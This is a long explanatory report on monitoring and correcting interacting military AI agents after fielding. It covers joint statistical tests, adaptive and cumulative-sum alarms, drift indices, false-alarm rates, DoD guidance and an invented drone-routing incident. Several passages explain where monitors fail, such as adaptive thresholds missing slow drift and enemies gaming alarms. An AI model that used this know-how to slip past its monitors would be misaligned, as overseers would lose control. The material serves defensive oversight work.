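A few systems keep learning in service. The same guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its crew might barely notice until a mission requires it to cross a ploughed field. A system that mostly meets routine situations can also forget what it learned in training about rare and important ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

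The hardest change to notice is the arrival of a new system nearby. When dust from a new drone scatters the supply convoy, for example, the convoy's maintenance records list no updates or new parts. If the convoy's programme retests only after its own updates, it will miss this change. The programme therefore needs to know about new systems that will share its roads, airspace or radio bands, even when they belong to another service.

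### Building a monitoring plan

An army might field surveillance drones from one maker and strike drones from another. Its staff would count a coordination failure whenever two drones come closer together than permitted or both go after a target that needs only one.

The plan starts with a baseline. Trial results supply the first one, but crews and weather in service will differ, so the staff should also record an early period of normal operations. This period must include enough sorties to estimate the failure rate precisely. Two failures in 100 sorties are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, while 20 failures in 1,000 sorties narrow the range to between 1.2% and 3.1%. The staff should keep the original baseline when they add newer ones, because a comparison with last month will not reveal a slow decline over two years.

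They then choose measures at three levels.

| Level | Examples | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Targets misidentified; missions abandoned | An ordinary fault, or drift in one system |
| Each link | Time from a surveillance report to a strike drone's response; how often each type gives way to the other | The two no longer respond to each other as they did in trials |
| Whole force | Coordination failures per 100 sorties; ground left unwatched | An interaction that none of the chosen links covers |

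Averages alone can hide problems. If the strike drones' average response time stays at 10 seconds but the usual range widens from 8–12 seconds to 2–18, some responses now come too late. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) recommends tracking this variation alongside the average, within single runs and across many. The paper was written for industries such as finance and healthcare, and argues that new agent systems fail mainly because their parts fit together badly. If that also holds for armed forces, the link measures deserve the most attention in the first months.

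Operators can report behaviour that no measure covers, such as a drone that "hesitates" near a certain vehicle. A report should take a minute or two to file, and the form should ask whether the crew switched the system off. Staff also need to count hours of use, because a drone that is never used will have no incidents. They can check how complete the reports are by comparing them with the on-board recorders. If the recorders show 40 near misses and crews reported 10 of them, the reports capture about a quarter.

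Thresholds should have two levels. Crossing the lower one requires an investigation, and crossing the higher one triggers the response that the approving authority agreed to. Writing both down before fielding makes it harder to move them later when an alarm is inconvenient.

Reviews should take place at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, and also after an update, the arrival of a new neighbouring system, a move to another region or a new enemy tactic. The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues recommend take effect at these reviews. Their paper describes the decision to field such systems as a continuing act, since some of the evidence can come only from service.

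Finally, the plan needs a named owner. The manager of the surveillance-drone programme cannot order changes to the strike drones, so the owner needs authority over both, or quick access to someone who has it. Officers change posts, so the plan should assign the duty to a post and name the current holder. Otherwise the alarms may go to someone who has already left.

### Why it is not enough to watch each agent

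Suppose two surveillance drones share a patrol strip. When one flies further north than usual, the other flies further south, so together they cover the strip. After an update, both sometimes fly north on the same sortie and leave the southern end unwatched. Each drone still flies north as often and as far as before, so a monitor that tracks them separately will record the same averages and spread and raise no alarm.

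A joint test can find the change. Let *x* and *y* be the two drones' distances north of their usual positions, in standard deviations, and let *r* be their normal correlation. The test calculates:

*D*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

If *r* is −0.9 and one drone is 1.5 standard deviations north while the other is 1.5 south, *D*² is about 2.4. If both are 1.5 north, *D*² is about 45. With normally distributed positions, *D*² exceeds 9.2 by chance only 1% of the time, so the second case clearly warrants an alarm. Neither position is odd by itself, since each drone strays at least that far from its average on about 13% of sorties.

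*D* is called the Mahalanobis distance. It works for any number of measures, but the amount of data needed grows quickly as measures are added. Twelve systems with three measures each give 630 correlations, far too many for a small force to estimate. It makes more sense to apply the test to the links that scored highest before the trials, and to add others when operators report something odd.

Joint measures also require a record of which systems interacted. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested giving agents identifiers so that a real-time monitor could track which ones interact and flag when their collective activity passes a threshold. A real-time monitor has to assess each event immediately, so it is best at enforcing clear rules such as a minimum distance. Analysts need stored records to look for gradual changes.

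### Shukla's adaptive thresholds

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combines the joint test with thresholds that adjust themselves. The method has four steps:

1. It expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations from its recent average.
2. It groups the measures into five scores, covering capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost.
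3. It raises an alarm when a score strays too far from its own moving average.
4. It applies the Mahalanobis test to all five scores, to catch unusual combinations such as a jump in efficiency with a drop in safety.

Shukla tested the method on simulated logs from office tasks such as drafting credit-risk memos. He inserted four kinds of problems and repeated each experiment ten times. When agents strayed from their goal, the method detected it in an average of 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and its false-positive rate was 0.9% instead of 4.5%. At a setting that caught 95% of all the inserted problems, the false-positive rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds.

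These results favour combining the two kinds of test, but the evidence is thin. The paper also used 8,400 logged events from a real office assistant but gives no separate results for them. It reports that the method beat fixed thresholds by 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the kinds of trouble, which does not match the 6.7-second difference in its own figures for straying goals.

A threshold that follows recent data can miss a gradual decline, which is a bigger problem in a long deployment than in a short simulation. The moving average in step 3 gives the newest value a weight of 0.25. If a score worsens by one point every week, the average never lags it by more than three points. An alarm set to go off at a five-point gap would therefore not sound all year, even though the score worsened by 52 points. Also comparing the score with the original baseline would catch this.

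### Rath's twelve measures of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index for groups of language-model agents whose behaviour changes as they work. The index combines 12 measures in four categories. The last column of the table adds examples from a command staff.

| Category and weight | Measures | Possible sign in a command staff |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, 30% | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | The same request produces a different plan in June than in March |
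| Tool use, 25% | Which tools the agent chooses; their order; their settings | The planning agent stops consulting the weather feed |
| Coordination, 25% | How often agents agree; messages needed per handover; whether agents keep to their roles | The supply agent starts choosing routes |
| Behavioural limits, 20% | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; how often people step in | Officers correct more and more orders |

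The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An index of 1 means perfect stability, and the alarm sounds when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive 50-interaction windows.

Rath tried the index only on 847 simulated workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, with computer-generated labels for right and wrong answers. In the simulation, agents completed 87.3% of tasks when stable and 50.6% after drifting. Combining three remedies reduced drift by 81.5%: condensing the agents' memories, steering work away from drifting agents and showing agents examples of their early behaviour. These numbers depend on how the simulation makes agents drift, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents drift. The paper's discussion of its limitations is misleading because it refers to data from financial services and 18 months of observation as if both were real.

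Some results are also partly circular. The paper reports that drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but the rate of intervention is one of the 12 measures that define drift.

Averaging is the larger problem for a military user. If every measure stands at 0.9 and the agents stop agreeing on anything, the agreement measure falls to zero but the index falls only to 0.825, so no alarm sounds. The whole coordination category could drop from 0.9 to 0.3 before the index reached 0.75. The index could therefore miss the changes that testers of interacting agents care about.

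The 12 measures still make a good checklist, and a staff could set a separate alarm on each, but this would produce more false alarms. If each measure has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is about 11%.

### An alarm for small, lasting changes

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up the excess over the expected level as time passes. This distinguishes a small rise that lasts for months, which probably has a cause, from a single bad week, which may be chance.

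Suppose the baseline is 2 coordination failures per 100 sorties and the staff want to detect a rise to 4. They choose an allowance, usually half the increase they want to detect, so here it is 1. After every 100 sorties, they subtract 3 (the baseline plus the allowance) from the number of failures and add the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, they set it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5.

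| Failures per 100 sorties | Total after period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 once, then 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |

Real counts vary from period to period. If failures occur independently at an average of 4 per 100 sorties, the alarm takes about five periods on average to sound. If the average stays at 2, a false alarm occurs about once in 190 periods. A simpler rule is to sound the alarm whenever a single period has seven or more failures. This produces false alarms about as rarely but takes nine periods on average to detect the same rise.

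The staff can also use the running total to estimate when the trouble began, by finding the last period in which it stood at zero. They can then check what changed soon afterwards, including any new neighbour. If failures come in clusters, for example because one crew causes several in a day, false alarms will be more frequent than these figures suggest.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

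Some monitors have to judge each sortie separately, for example by looking for signs that two drones have begun to react to each other in a loop. Suppose such a loop occurs once in 2,000 sorties, and the monitor detects 90% of real cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other sorties. It would then raise about 22 false alarms for every real case it detects.

In 20,000 sorties there are 10 real cases, and the monitor finds 9. It also raises about 200 false alarms on the remaining 19,990 sorties, so only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. If each alarm takes an analyst two hours to examine, the analyst spends about 400 of the 418 hours on false alarms, and may start closing alarms without reading them.

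Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more cases. A monitor that caught all 10 cases would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. Shukla's method caught 95% of the trouble at a setting with a 7.5% false-alarm rate. If those rates applied to these sorties, fewer than one alarm in 150 would be real.

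A second check on each alarm is often the cheapest way to reduce false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, so about 45% are real. But the force then misses about two real cases in ten instead of one. The second check must use different evidence from the first, such as ground radar instead of the drones' own position reports, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

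The staff can also sort alarms by possible harm. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method from safety-critical industries, to rank failures automatically by severity. An alarm that might mean a drone is tracking friendly troops should go to the front of the queue even if it is probably false.

### What makes military monitoring harder

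Jamming removes data from the sorties that matter most. If drones have coordination failures on 1% of ordinary sorties and 15% of jammed ones, and the enemy jams one sortie in five, the overall rate is 3.8%. A monitor that relies on live transmissions from unjammed drones will report 1%. Radio silence creates the same gap. Crews can recover some of the missing data from onboard recorders after landing, but they lose the records of drones that crash or are shot down. The staff should therefore report the number of sorties that returned no data next to every failure rate.

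*Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a distributed ledger, a shared record that does not depend on a central server. Ideally, each agent would hold a full copy of the group's commands, positions and internal states, and the agents would agree on the order of events. This would help investigators of reaction loops establish which agent acted first, since central collection can get the order wrong in large systems. But the agents cannot agree on the order while jamming stops them from communicating. An enemy who captured one drone might also obtain the whole group's record, so the records would need strong encryption.

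Secrecy and contracts also make it harder to combine data. The surveillance drone's records may have a higher classification than the strike drone's, and each manufacturer may hold the records for its own drone, so nobody can calculate a measure that depends on both. As a compromise, each programme could release only the times, positions and types of events, which is enough to count near misses without revealing how a sensor works. A cleared team with access to the full records could then investigate the serious near misses. As with trial records, the purchase contract should secure the rights to this data.

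Small fleets produce too little data for the cumulative-sum alarm to detect problems quickly. A unit that flies 20 sorties a month needs five months to complete one of the alarm's periods, so a steady 4 failures per 100 sorties would take 25 months to trigger it. Counting near misses, which are more common than failures, speeds up detection. Combining data from several units does too, although the average may then hide a problem in one unit.

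Many systems will spend years in service with very little combat. If their alarms are set from peacetime data, every alarm may sound at once on the first day of a war, so wartime thresholds have to come from realistic exercises. It also helps to run the same simulated mission every month with the current versions of all the systems. Because the mission never changes, a lasting difference in the results must come from the systems or the simulator. The Department of Defense recommends regularly testing fielded systems in realistic scenarios and having a red team try to make them fail.

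Enemies can manipulate the monitor as well as the drones. They could introduce decoys so gradually that an adaptive threshold adjusts to them, or provoke harmless alarms until the commander grounds the fleet or ignores the warnings. Comparing behaviour with a fixed original baseline makes the first tactic harder, and keeping the thresholds secret makes both harder. A person also needs to decide how to respond to repeated alarms, because a rule that automatically grounds the fleet after five alarms would let the enemy ground it by triggering five.

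### What US guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI asks for monitoring in several places:

- The test strategy must include a monitoring plan that identifies changes in design or environment that may call for more testing.
- It must also list the measures that need re-evaluation in service as sensors, data feeds and threats change.
- The programme manager must set criteria that trigger further testing and reporting after fielding.
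- Operational test agencies must support the evaluation of any change in performance, whether it comes from a deliberate update or from drift.
- Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift (a change in the inputs a model receives) in good time, and must support safeguards such as automatic alerts.

Data-drift detection could catch some interactions, since dust from a new drone is an unfamiliar input for the convoy. It would miss the two surveillance drones that both fly north if each still receives its usual kind of input. The monitoring plan is more promising, because "environment" can reasonably include neighbouring systems. The manual does not say so, and a planner should write it into the plan. The manual also leaves planners to choose the length of the baseline, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the interval between reviews.

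The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebooks on AI and autonomy go further, but they are only advisory. The AI guidebook advises planners to detect drift, emergent behaviour and loss of robustness after fielding. It says that this requires continued funding for test teams and tools that a conventional programme would wind down at this point, and that contracts must guarantee the government timely access to test information. The autonomy guidebook calls for continuous monitoring through data logs, telemetry and user feedback. It acknowledges that such monitoring takes people and money, can disrupt operations and creates security risks.

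ai.mil's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, takes the form of questions that an organisation asks itself. They include whether it has tools for continuous monitoring, clear indicators for retiring a capability and a way to feed results back into its models. An office can answer yes to all of these while watching each system separately, so a useful extra question would be who monitors the links between its systems and those of other offices.

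Requirements and promises are much easier to find in public than evidence of monitoring. In the launch announcement for Agent Network, which Richard and colleagues quote, the department commits to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. That promise matters more because the 2024 manual's monitoring rules may not apply to the network. The department could let outsiders check the promise without revealing any thresholds by publishing the date of the last review, the number of alarms that staff investigated and the office responsible.

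## Responding when undesirable behaviour appears in the field

When an alarm turns out to be real, the force has to protect its people, find the cause and fix it, often while troops still depend on the systems involved. An invented incident shows how these tasks can conflict.

Two routes lead to a forward base, one along a river valley and one over a ridge. Army drones bring supplies, and Air Force surveillance drones fly in to recharge. Enemy guns have been shooting down the surveillance drones, so the Air Force issues an update that makes its drones favour whichever route a supply drone has just flown safely. Nine days later, both types are crowding the same route. Near misses have risen from 2 to 9 per 100 surveillance flights, and an alarm sounds.

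### Containing the problem

The duty officer gives the valley to the supply drones and the ridge to the surveillance drones. This takes minutes, and the officer doesn't need to know what caused the behaviour, but the enemy can soon predict which drones will fly where. Porter and colleagues want testers to compare how quickly an enemy learns to exploit a system's behaviour with how quickly their own side can respond. If enemy gunners need four days to notice the pattern and the repair takes twenty days, the officer should swap the routes at irregular intervals, after checking that no drone is already on its way.

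If bad weather closes the ridge, the drones have to fly through the valley one at a time. Suppose each flight through it takes six minutes and the officer adds a two-minute margin. The valley can then handle seven flights an hour. If the base needs ten an hour, twelve flights will be waiting after four hours, so someone has to decide which go first.

### Saving the evidence and warning other units

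If a drone's recorder holds ten flights and the drone flies four times a day, the record of the first near miss is lost after two and a half days. Reinstalling software may erase more. Staff should therefore copy the flight records from both types of drone before anyone changes the software, and include uneventful flights for comparison. If the base can spare them, it should also set aside one drone of each type in its current condition. Staff should log when the officer separated the routes, because near misses will fall after that whether or not the software has been fixed.

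Other units need a warning that identifies the combination of software version, partner drone and shared route that causes trouble, and tells them what to do for now. Units that fly both types but have not installed the update can then weigh the risk of collisions against the risk from enemy guns. A warning that the surveillance drones are unsafe, without those details, would lead units that have no supply drones to ground useful aircraft.

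Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist from the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), calls for programmes to enter near misses in a shared incident repository. This helps designers later, but units flying that night need to be told about a near miss directly.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

Analysts rerun the flights in simulation with the old and new software. Near misses rise only when updated surveillance drones and supply drones fly together. The supply drones have always preferred a route that a surveillance drone has just flown, because the surveillance drone would have spotted any danger. Now the surveillance drones also follow the supply drones.

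Suppose the two types arrive alternately, and a supply drone takes the same route as the surveillance drone ahead of it 90% of the time. Before the update, surveillance drones chose at random, so they took the same route as the supply drone ahead 50% of the time. Starting with a surveillance drone, the chance that five drones in a row took the same route was 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 20%. If surveillance drones also follow the drone ahead 90% of the time after the update, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

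Making either type of drone choose at random would bring the figure back to 20%. Porter and colleagues note that repairing the older system is sometimes easier, especially if the new one needs the triggering behaviour to do its job. Here, following protects the new surveillance drones from the guns, so the engineers change the older supply drones.

Rolling back the update would be quicker, but it could lead to more drone losses than it prevents. Suppose the update cut losses to gunfire from 3 to 1 per 100 surveillance flights, and one near miss in 30 becomes a collision that destroys both drones. The seven extra near misses would then destroy about half a drone per 100 flights on average, while a rollback would lose two more to gunfire. Rolling back might be the better choice if the collisions happened above a crowded camp.

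The drones may not be the only systems that need correcting. A planning agent at headquarters may have stored a note that the valley is the usual route, and it could keep sending drones there after the repair. Richard and colleagues divide this kind of correction into three abilities:

- judging whether a stored item is still a valid basis for action;
- getting the correction to everything that depends on the item in time;
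- restoring a reliable baseline without discarding everything the agent has learned.

Restoring the agent's memory from before the update would remove the note, but also yesterday's report of a mined road.

### Retesting and returning to service

Testers should fly the repaired supply drones alone, then with the surveillance drones, then among the helicopters and other traffic that use the base. They should also check that the repair has not removed useful behaviour. For example, the supply drones no longer follow a scout, so more of them may be shot down.

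A short live test could miss a failed repair. If the near-miss rate were still 9%, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no near misses in 20 independent flights. The test would need 32 flights to bring that chance below 5%.

Field data will not show whether the repair works while the routes remain separate, because separation prevents near misses either way. The approving authority could first allow shared routes at one base in daylight, after recording the near-miss rate at which it would separate them again. Other bases would follow once they had installed the repair.

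### The remedies compared

The times in the table are rough guesses for an incident of this kind.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems in space or time | Minutes | Predictable routes, fewer flights | The cause, which reappears when systems share space again |
| Narrow the operating limits | Hours | Lost missions; units may break the limits under pressure | Trouble within the remaining limits |
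| Limit actions at run time | Hours if the software already allows it, otherwise months | Systems may block one another | Situations that the rule's authors did not foresee |
| Disengage the systems | Seconds | Troops lose support | Everything except the immediate danger |
| Roll back the software | Hours to days | Old faults return; partners may have changed | The need that the update met |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Other learned behaviour may change | Trouble that starts with a partner |
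| Change tactics | Hours to days | More work for crews | Cases in which crews forget or are too busy |
| Retrain crews | Weeks | Crews spend time away from their duties | Interactions too fast for people |
| Adopt common behavioural standards | Years | A shared weakness that an enemy can exploit | Older and allied systems that don't comply |

Quick remedies are mostly stopgaps until the slower ones are ready. Once the near misses stop, the repair seems less urgent and a temporary separation can easily become permanent, so each temporary measure should have an expiry date.

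Run-time limits can be very effective where engineers can state the rule precisely. For agents whose behaviour varies, Richard and colleagues describe "behavioral contracts", which set a minimum probability that the agent will comply. That minimum needs to be high, because if each flight complies 99.5% of the time and a base handles 40 independent flights a day, there is about an 18% chance of at least one breach on any given day.

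How long retraining takes depends partly on which model the buyer chose years earlier. A model tuned closely to one sensor or task may outperform other models but adapt badly to a change, so a buyer who compares only peak performance may choose the system that takes longest to retrain. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how much time, data and computing power a system needs to regain its original performance after a sensor change.

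### When a remedy causes new trouble

Suppose engineers add a rule that no drone may enter the valley while another aircraft is in it. The rule works for weeks. Then a damaged surveillance drone stops halfway and hovers while it waits for an operator whom jamming has cut off. Supply drones wait at the entrance until their batteries run low, then turn back, and the base runs short of ammunition even though every drone has obeyed the rule. The rule needs an exception for long waits. For example, after three minutes a waiting drone could ask a person what to do, and take the ridge route if nobody answers.

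A rollback can fail because the other systems have changed since the older version was in use. Suppose the supply drones have learned to expect a position report from nearby aircraft every half-second, but the older surveillance software sends one every two seconds. The supply drones treat the gap as a lost aircraft and climb out of its way, into the helicopters' airspace. The surveillance software worked well in March alongside the version of the supply drones then in use. A force therefore needs a record of which versions it has tested together, and may have to roll back several systems at once.

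In this incident, ordering all airborne drones to return immediately would send them towards the base together, probably by the shortest route, and worsen the crowding. It would also leave a patrol without the surveillance it was relying on. If there is no immediate danger, the duty officer could stop new launches, bring the drones back one by one and keep one above the patrol until it reaches cover. Crews should rehearse this in simulation, because an emergency order also affects the behaviour of every drone that receives it.

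Installing the repair can also cause problems. Tradewind AI's checklist includes checking whether an update will involve risky downtime. The base could update four of its 20 supply drones a day to keep the others flying, but old and new versions would then share the routes for most of a week. Testers should include that mixture in the retest.

### Who may order a rollback

Any participant can halt a trial on a test range, where stopping does little harm. Because stopping in the field can lead to deaths, each person's authority there should match how widely their decision applies. A crew can disengage its own drone, and the duty officer can separate routes or suspend launches at the base. A fleet-wide rollback needs one post with authority over both services' drones, and a deputy who can act when the post-holder is out of contact.

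The Department of Defense requires test organisations to support automatic disengagement and the ability to revert to earlier versions or safer modes. Tradewind AI's checklist calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither names the person who decides, so testers and programme managers have to settle several questions before fielding:

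- On authority, who can order a rollback when two services own the systems, and can a local commander refuse or delay it?
- On expertise, who can explain at any hour what the earlier version lacks and which partners it still fits? If only the manufacturer's engineers can, does the contract oblige them to answer during a war?
- On audit, who records the reasons for the decision, and who outside the programme reviews them later? The review should include decisions to leave an update in place.

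### Who has to repair the fault

In the invented incident, the Army can correctly say that its drones have not changed, and the Air Force can correctly reply that its update works as specified. Porter and colleagues predict this dispute but leave the Pentagon to settle it.

One reasonable policy would decide separately who does the work and who pays for it. Suppose the Army could repair its drones in three weeks for $2 million, while the Air Force would need ten weeks and $5 million. The Army should do the work, but it would have a reason to delay if it also had to pay. The Air Force could reimburse it and still save $3 million. A joint official could give the two services a few days to agree, and decide for them if they don't.

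Always charging the programme that issued the latest update for repairs would be simpler, but it would discourage useful updates and give owners of older systems less reason to make them adaptable. CNAS recommends that the services appoint or empower leaders responsible for keeping autonomous systems interoperable. Those leaders could negotiate repairs, though they may still disagree.

### What should reopen testing or approval

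Declared changes are the easiest triggers to write down. In the passage of Directive 3000.09 that Tradewind AI quotes, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. The list does not mention nearby friendly systems, though officials could read "operational environments" broadly enough to include them. Porter and colleagues would go further and retest the whole group when a new autonomous system joins it.

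Richard and colleagues suggest that approval could also be reopened when measurements show a change in how agents interact. They draw on a proposal for behaviour-triggered approval modelled on aviation and nuclear power. The rule would refer to a class of indicators, so that officials could adopt a better measure later without rewriting the rule. In the invented incident, this trigger would have reopened approval even if nobody had reported the update.

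The rule's weakness is that nobody has validated its thresholds. Richard and colleagues say a primary unresolved issue is how much change, and of what kind, should lead to revalidation, rollback or retirement. False alarms make the thresholds harder to set. The cumulative-sum alarm described earlier gives a false alarm about once in 190 periods of 100 sorties. A force that monitors 40 links, each with 200 sorties a week, would get one every two to three weeks. If every false alarm suspended an approval, commanders would soon stop trusting the rule.

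A two-step trigger would be more workable. The alarm would reopen testing of the affected link. The authority would reopen its approval if the retest found a higher failure rate than it had accepted, or if testers could not finish by a set date.

The paper also suggests keeping a frozen copy of an agent as approved, occasionally feeding it a sample of live inputs and comparing its behaviour with the fielded agent's. This could reduce the work. The comparison shows how far accumulated memory has changed one agent, but it is less useful for interactions because the other agents never respond to the copy.

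The other is a change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices. It authorises a limited range of changes in advance, so engineers can make small repairs without waiting for new approval. For the two drone types, the authority could let each follow the other up to 70% of the time. In the worst case, five in a row would share a route 24% of the time, close to the original 20%. If two authorities each set that limit at 90% without consulting the other, they would recreate the incident.

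### Common behavioural standards

Crews from different units can share airspace because they have learned the same procedures. In announcing its report, CNAS (2025) argued that autonomous systems will have to be preprogrammed to coordinate, even when they come from different developers. Existing technical standards mainly cover how machines communicate, and CNAS proposes adding behavioural standards for how they act around one another, such as automatically keeping their movements and fire from conflicting. The testing community would certify that systems are sufficiently interoperable.

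One standard could replace the separate agreements that each new system would otherwise need with every older one. A simple rule, such as giving way to the drone with less battery power, could prevent many near misses at the valley entrance.

That rule would not stop both types from choosing the valley, and a more ambitious one could make matters worse. Suppose the standard tells every drone to change routes when more than two others are on the same route. Six drones that enter the valley together would all switch to the ridge, then all switch back. Each drone would be following the standard, so certifying them one at a time would miss the problem. Letting each drone switch with a probability of one half would usually break up the group, but testers would still need to fly mixed groups to check.

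An enemy can also learn a rule that is published or easy to observe. If drones give way to any drone with a nearly empty battery, a decoy imitating one could hold up a whole supply flight. Standards therefore look most promising for brief, common encounters, with some protection against impostors, and less promising for choices that an enemy would gain from predicting.

### What operators need to know

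Operators are often the first to see odd behaviour, and they must decide whether to intervene. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, argues that current Air Force guidance prepares them badly for that decision. Search is a test pilot and the first in the Air Force to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to work with piloted ones. Traditional procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an agent may find a good solution that its operator did not anticipate. Search wants a manual that teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

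The shared manual would apply to every aircraft that uses similar agents. In Search's example, one corner of a patrol area closes, and an agent cuts across it to cover more ground. Under present guidance, the response would be a change at Air Force level, an amendment to one aircraft's manual, or nothing. The shared manual would give crews a common way to diagnose the behaviour and let the service pass the lesson to every fleet.

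Search would rate a task by how difficult it is for the agent. An agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in a differently shaped area. The manual would state the risk as a probability and include how much attention the operator has available. Search estimates that a person landing drones with a joystick can handle one at a time, while someone managing fixed patrols might supervise hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give a command only once every five minutes, which is far too slow to prevent a near miss between two drones.

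Crews have good reason to judge surprises on their merits, but they may lack the information to do so when agents interact. In the invented incident, an Air Force crew sees its drone follow a route that has just proved safe, which looks smart, and the Army crew sees the same. The behaviour is harmful only in combination, which neither crew can see from its own screen. The manual should therefore give probabilities for combinations of systems as well as single tasks, and ask crews to report surprises even when they judge them harmless. It would also have to be a joint manual, because Air Force guidance would not reach the Army crew.

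Search writes from experience and offers no measurements. The Air Force could test the idea cheaply by showing crews recordings of surprising behaviour, some harmless and some dangerous. It could then compare the decisions of crews who had studied a draft manual with those of crews who had not.

Crews need a short notice with every update, repair or rollback, whether or not the manual changes. The notice for the surveillance drones should have said that they would now follow supply drones, listed the partner agents testers had flown them with, and explained what to do if a route became crowded. After the repair, another notice should list the workarounds crews should drop. Otherwise, a crew that has spent a month steering its drones away from the valley may keep doing so, and the next monitoring data will reflect that habit instead of the repaired software's behaviour.
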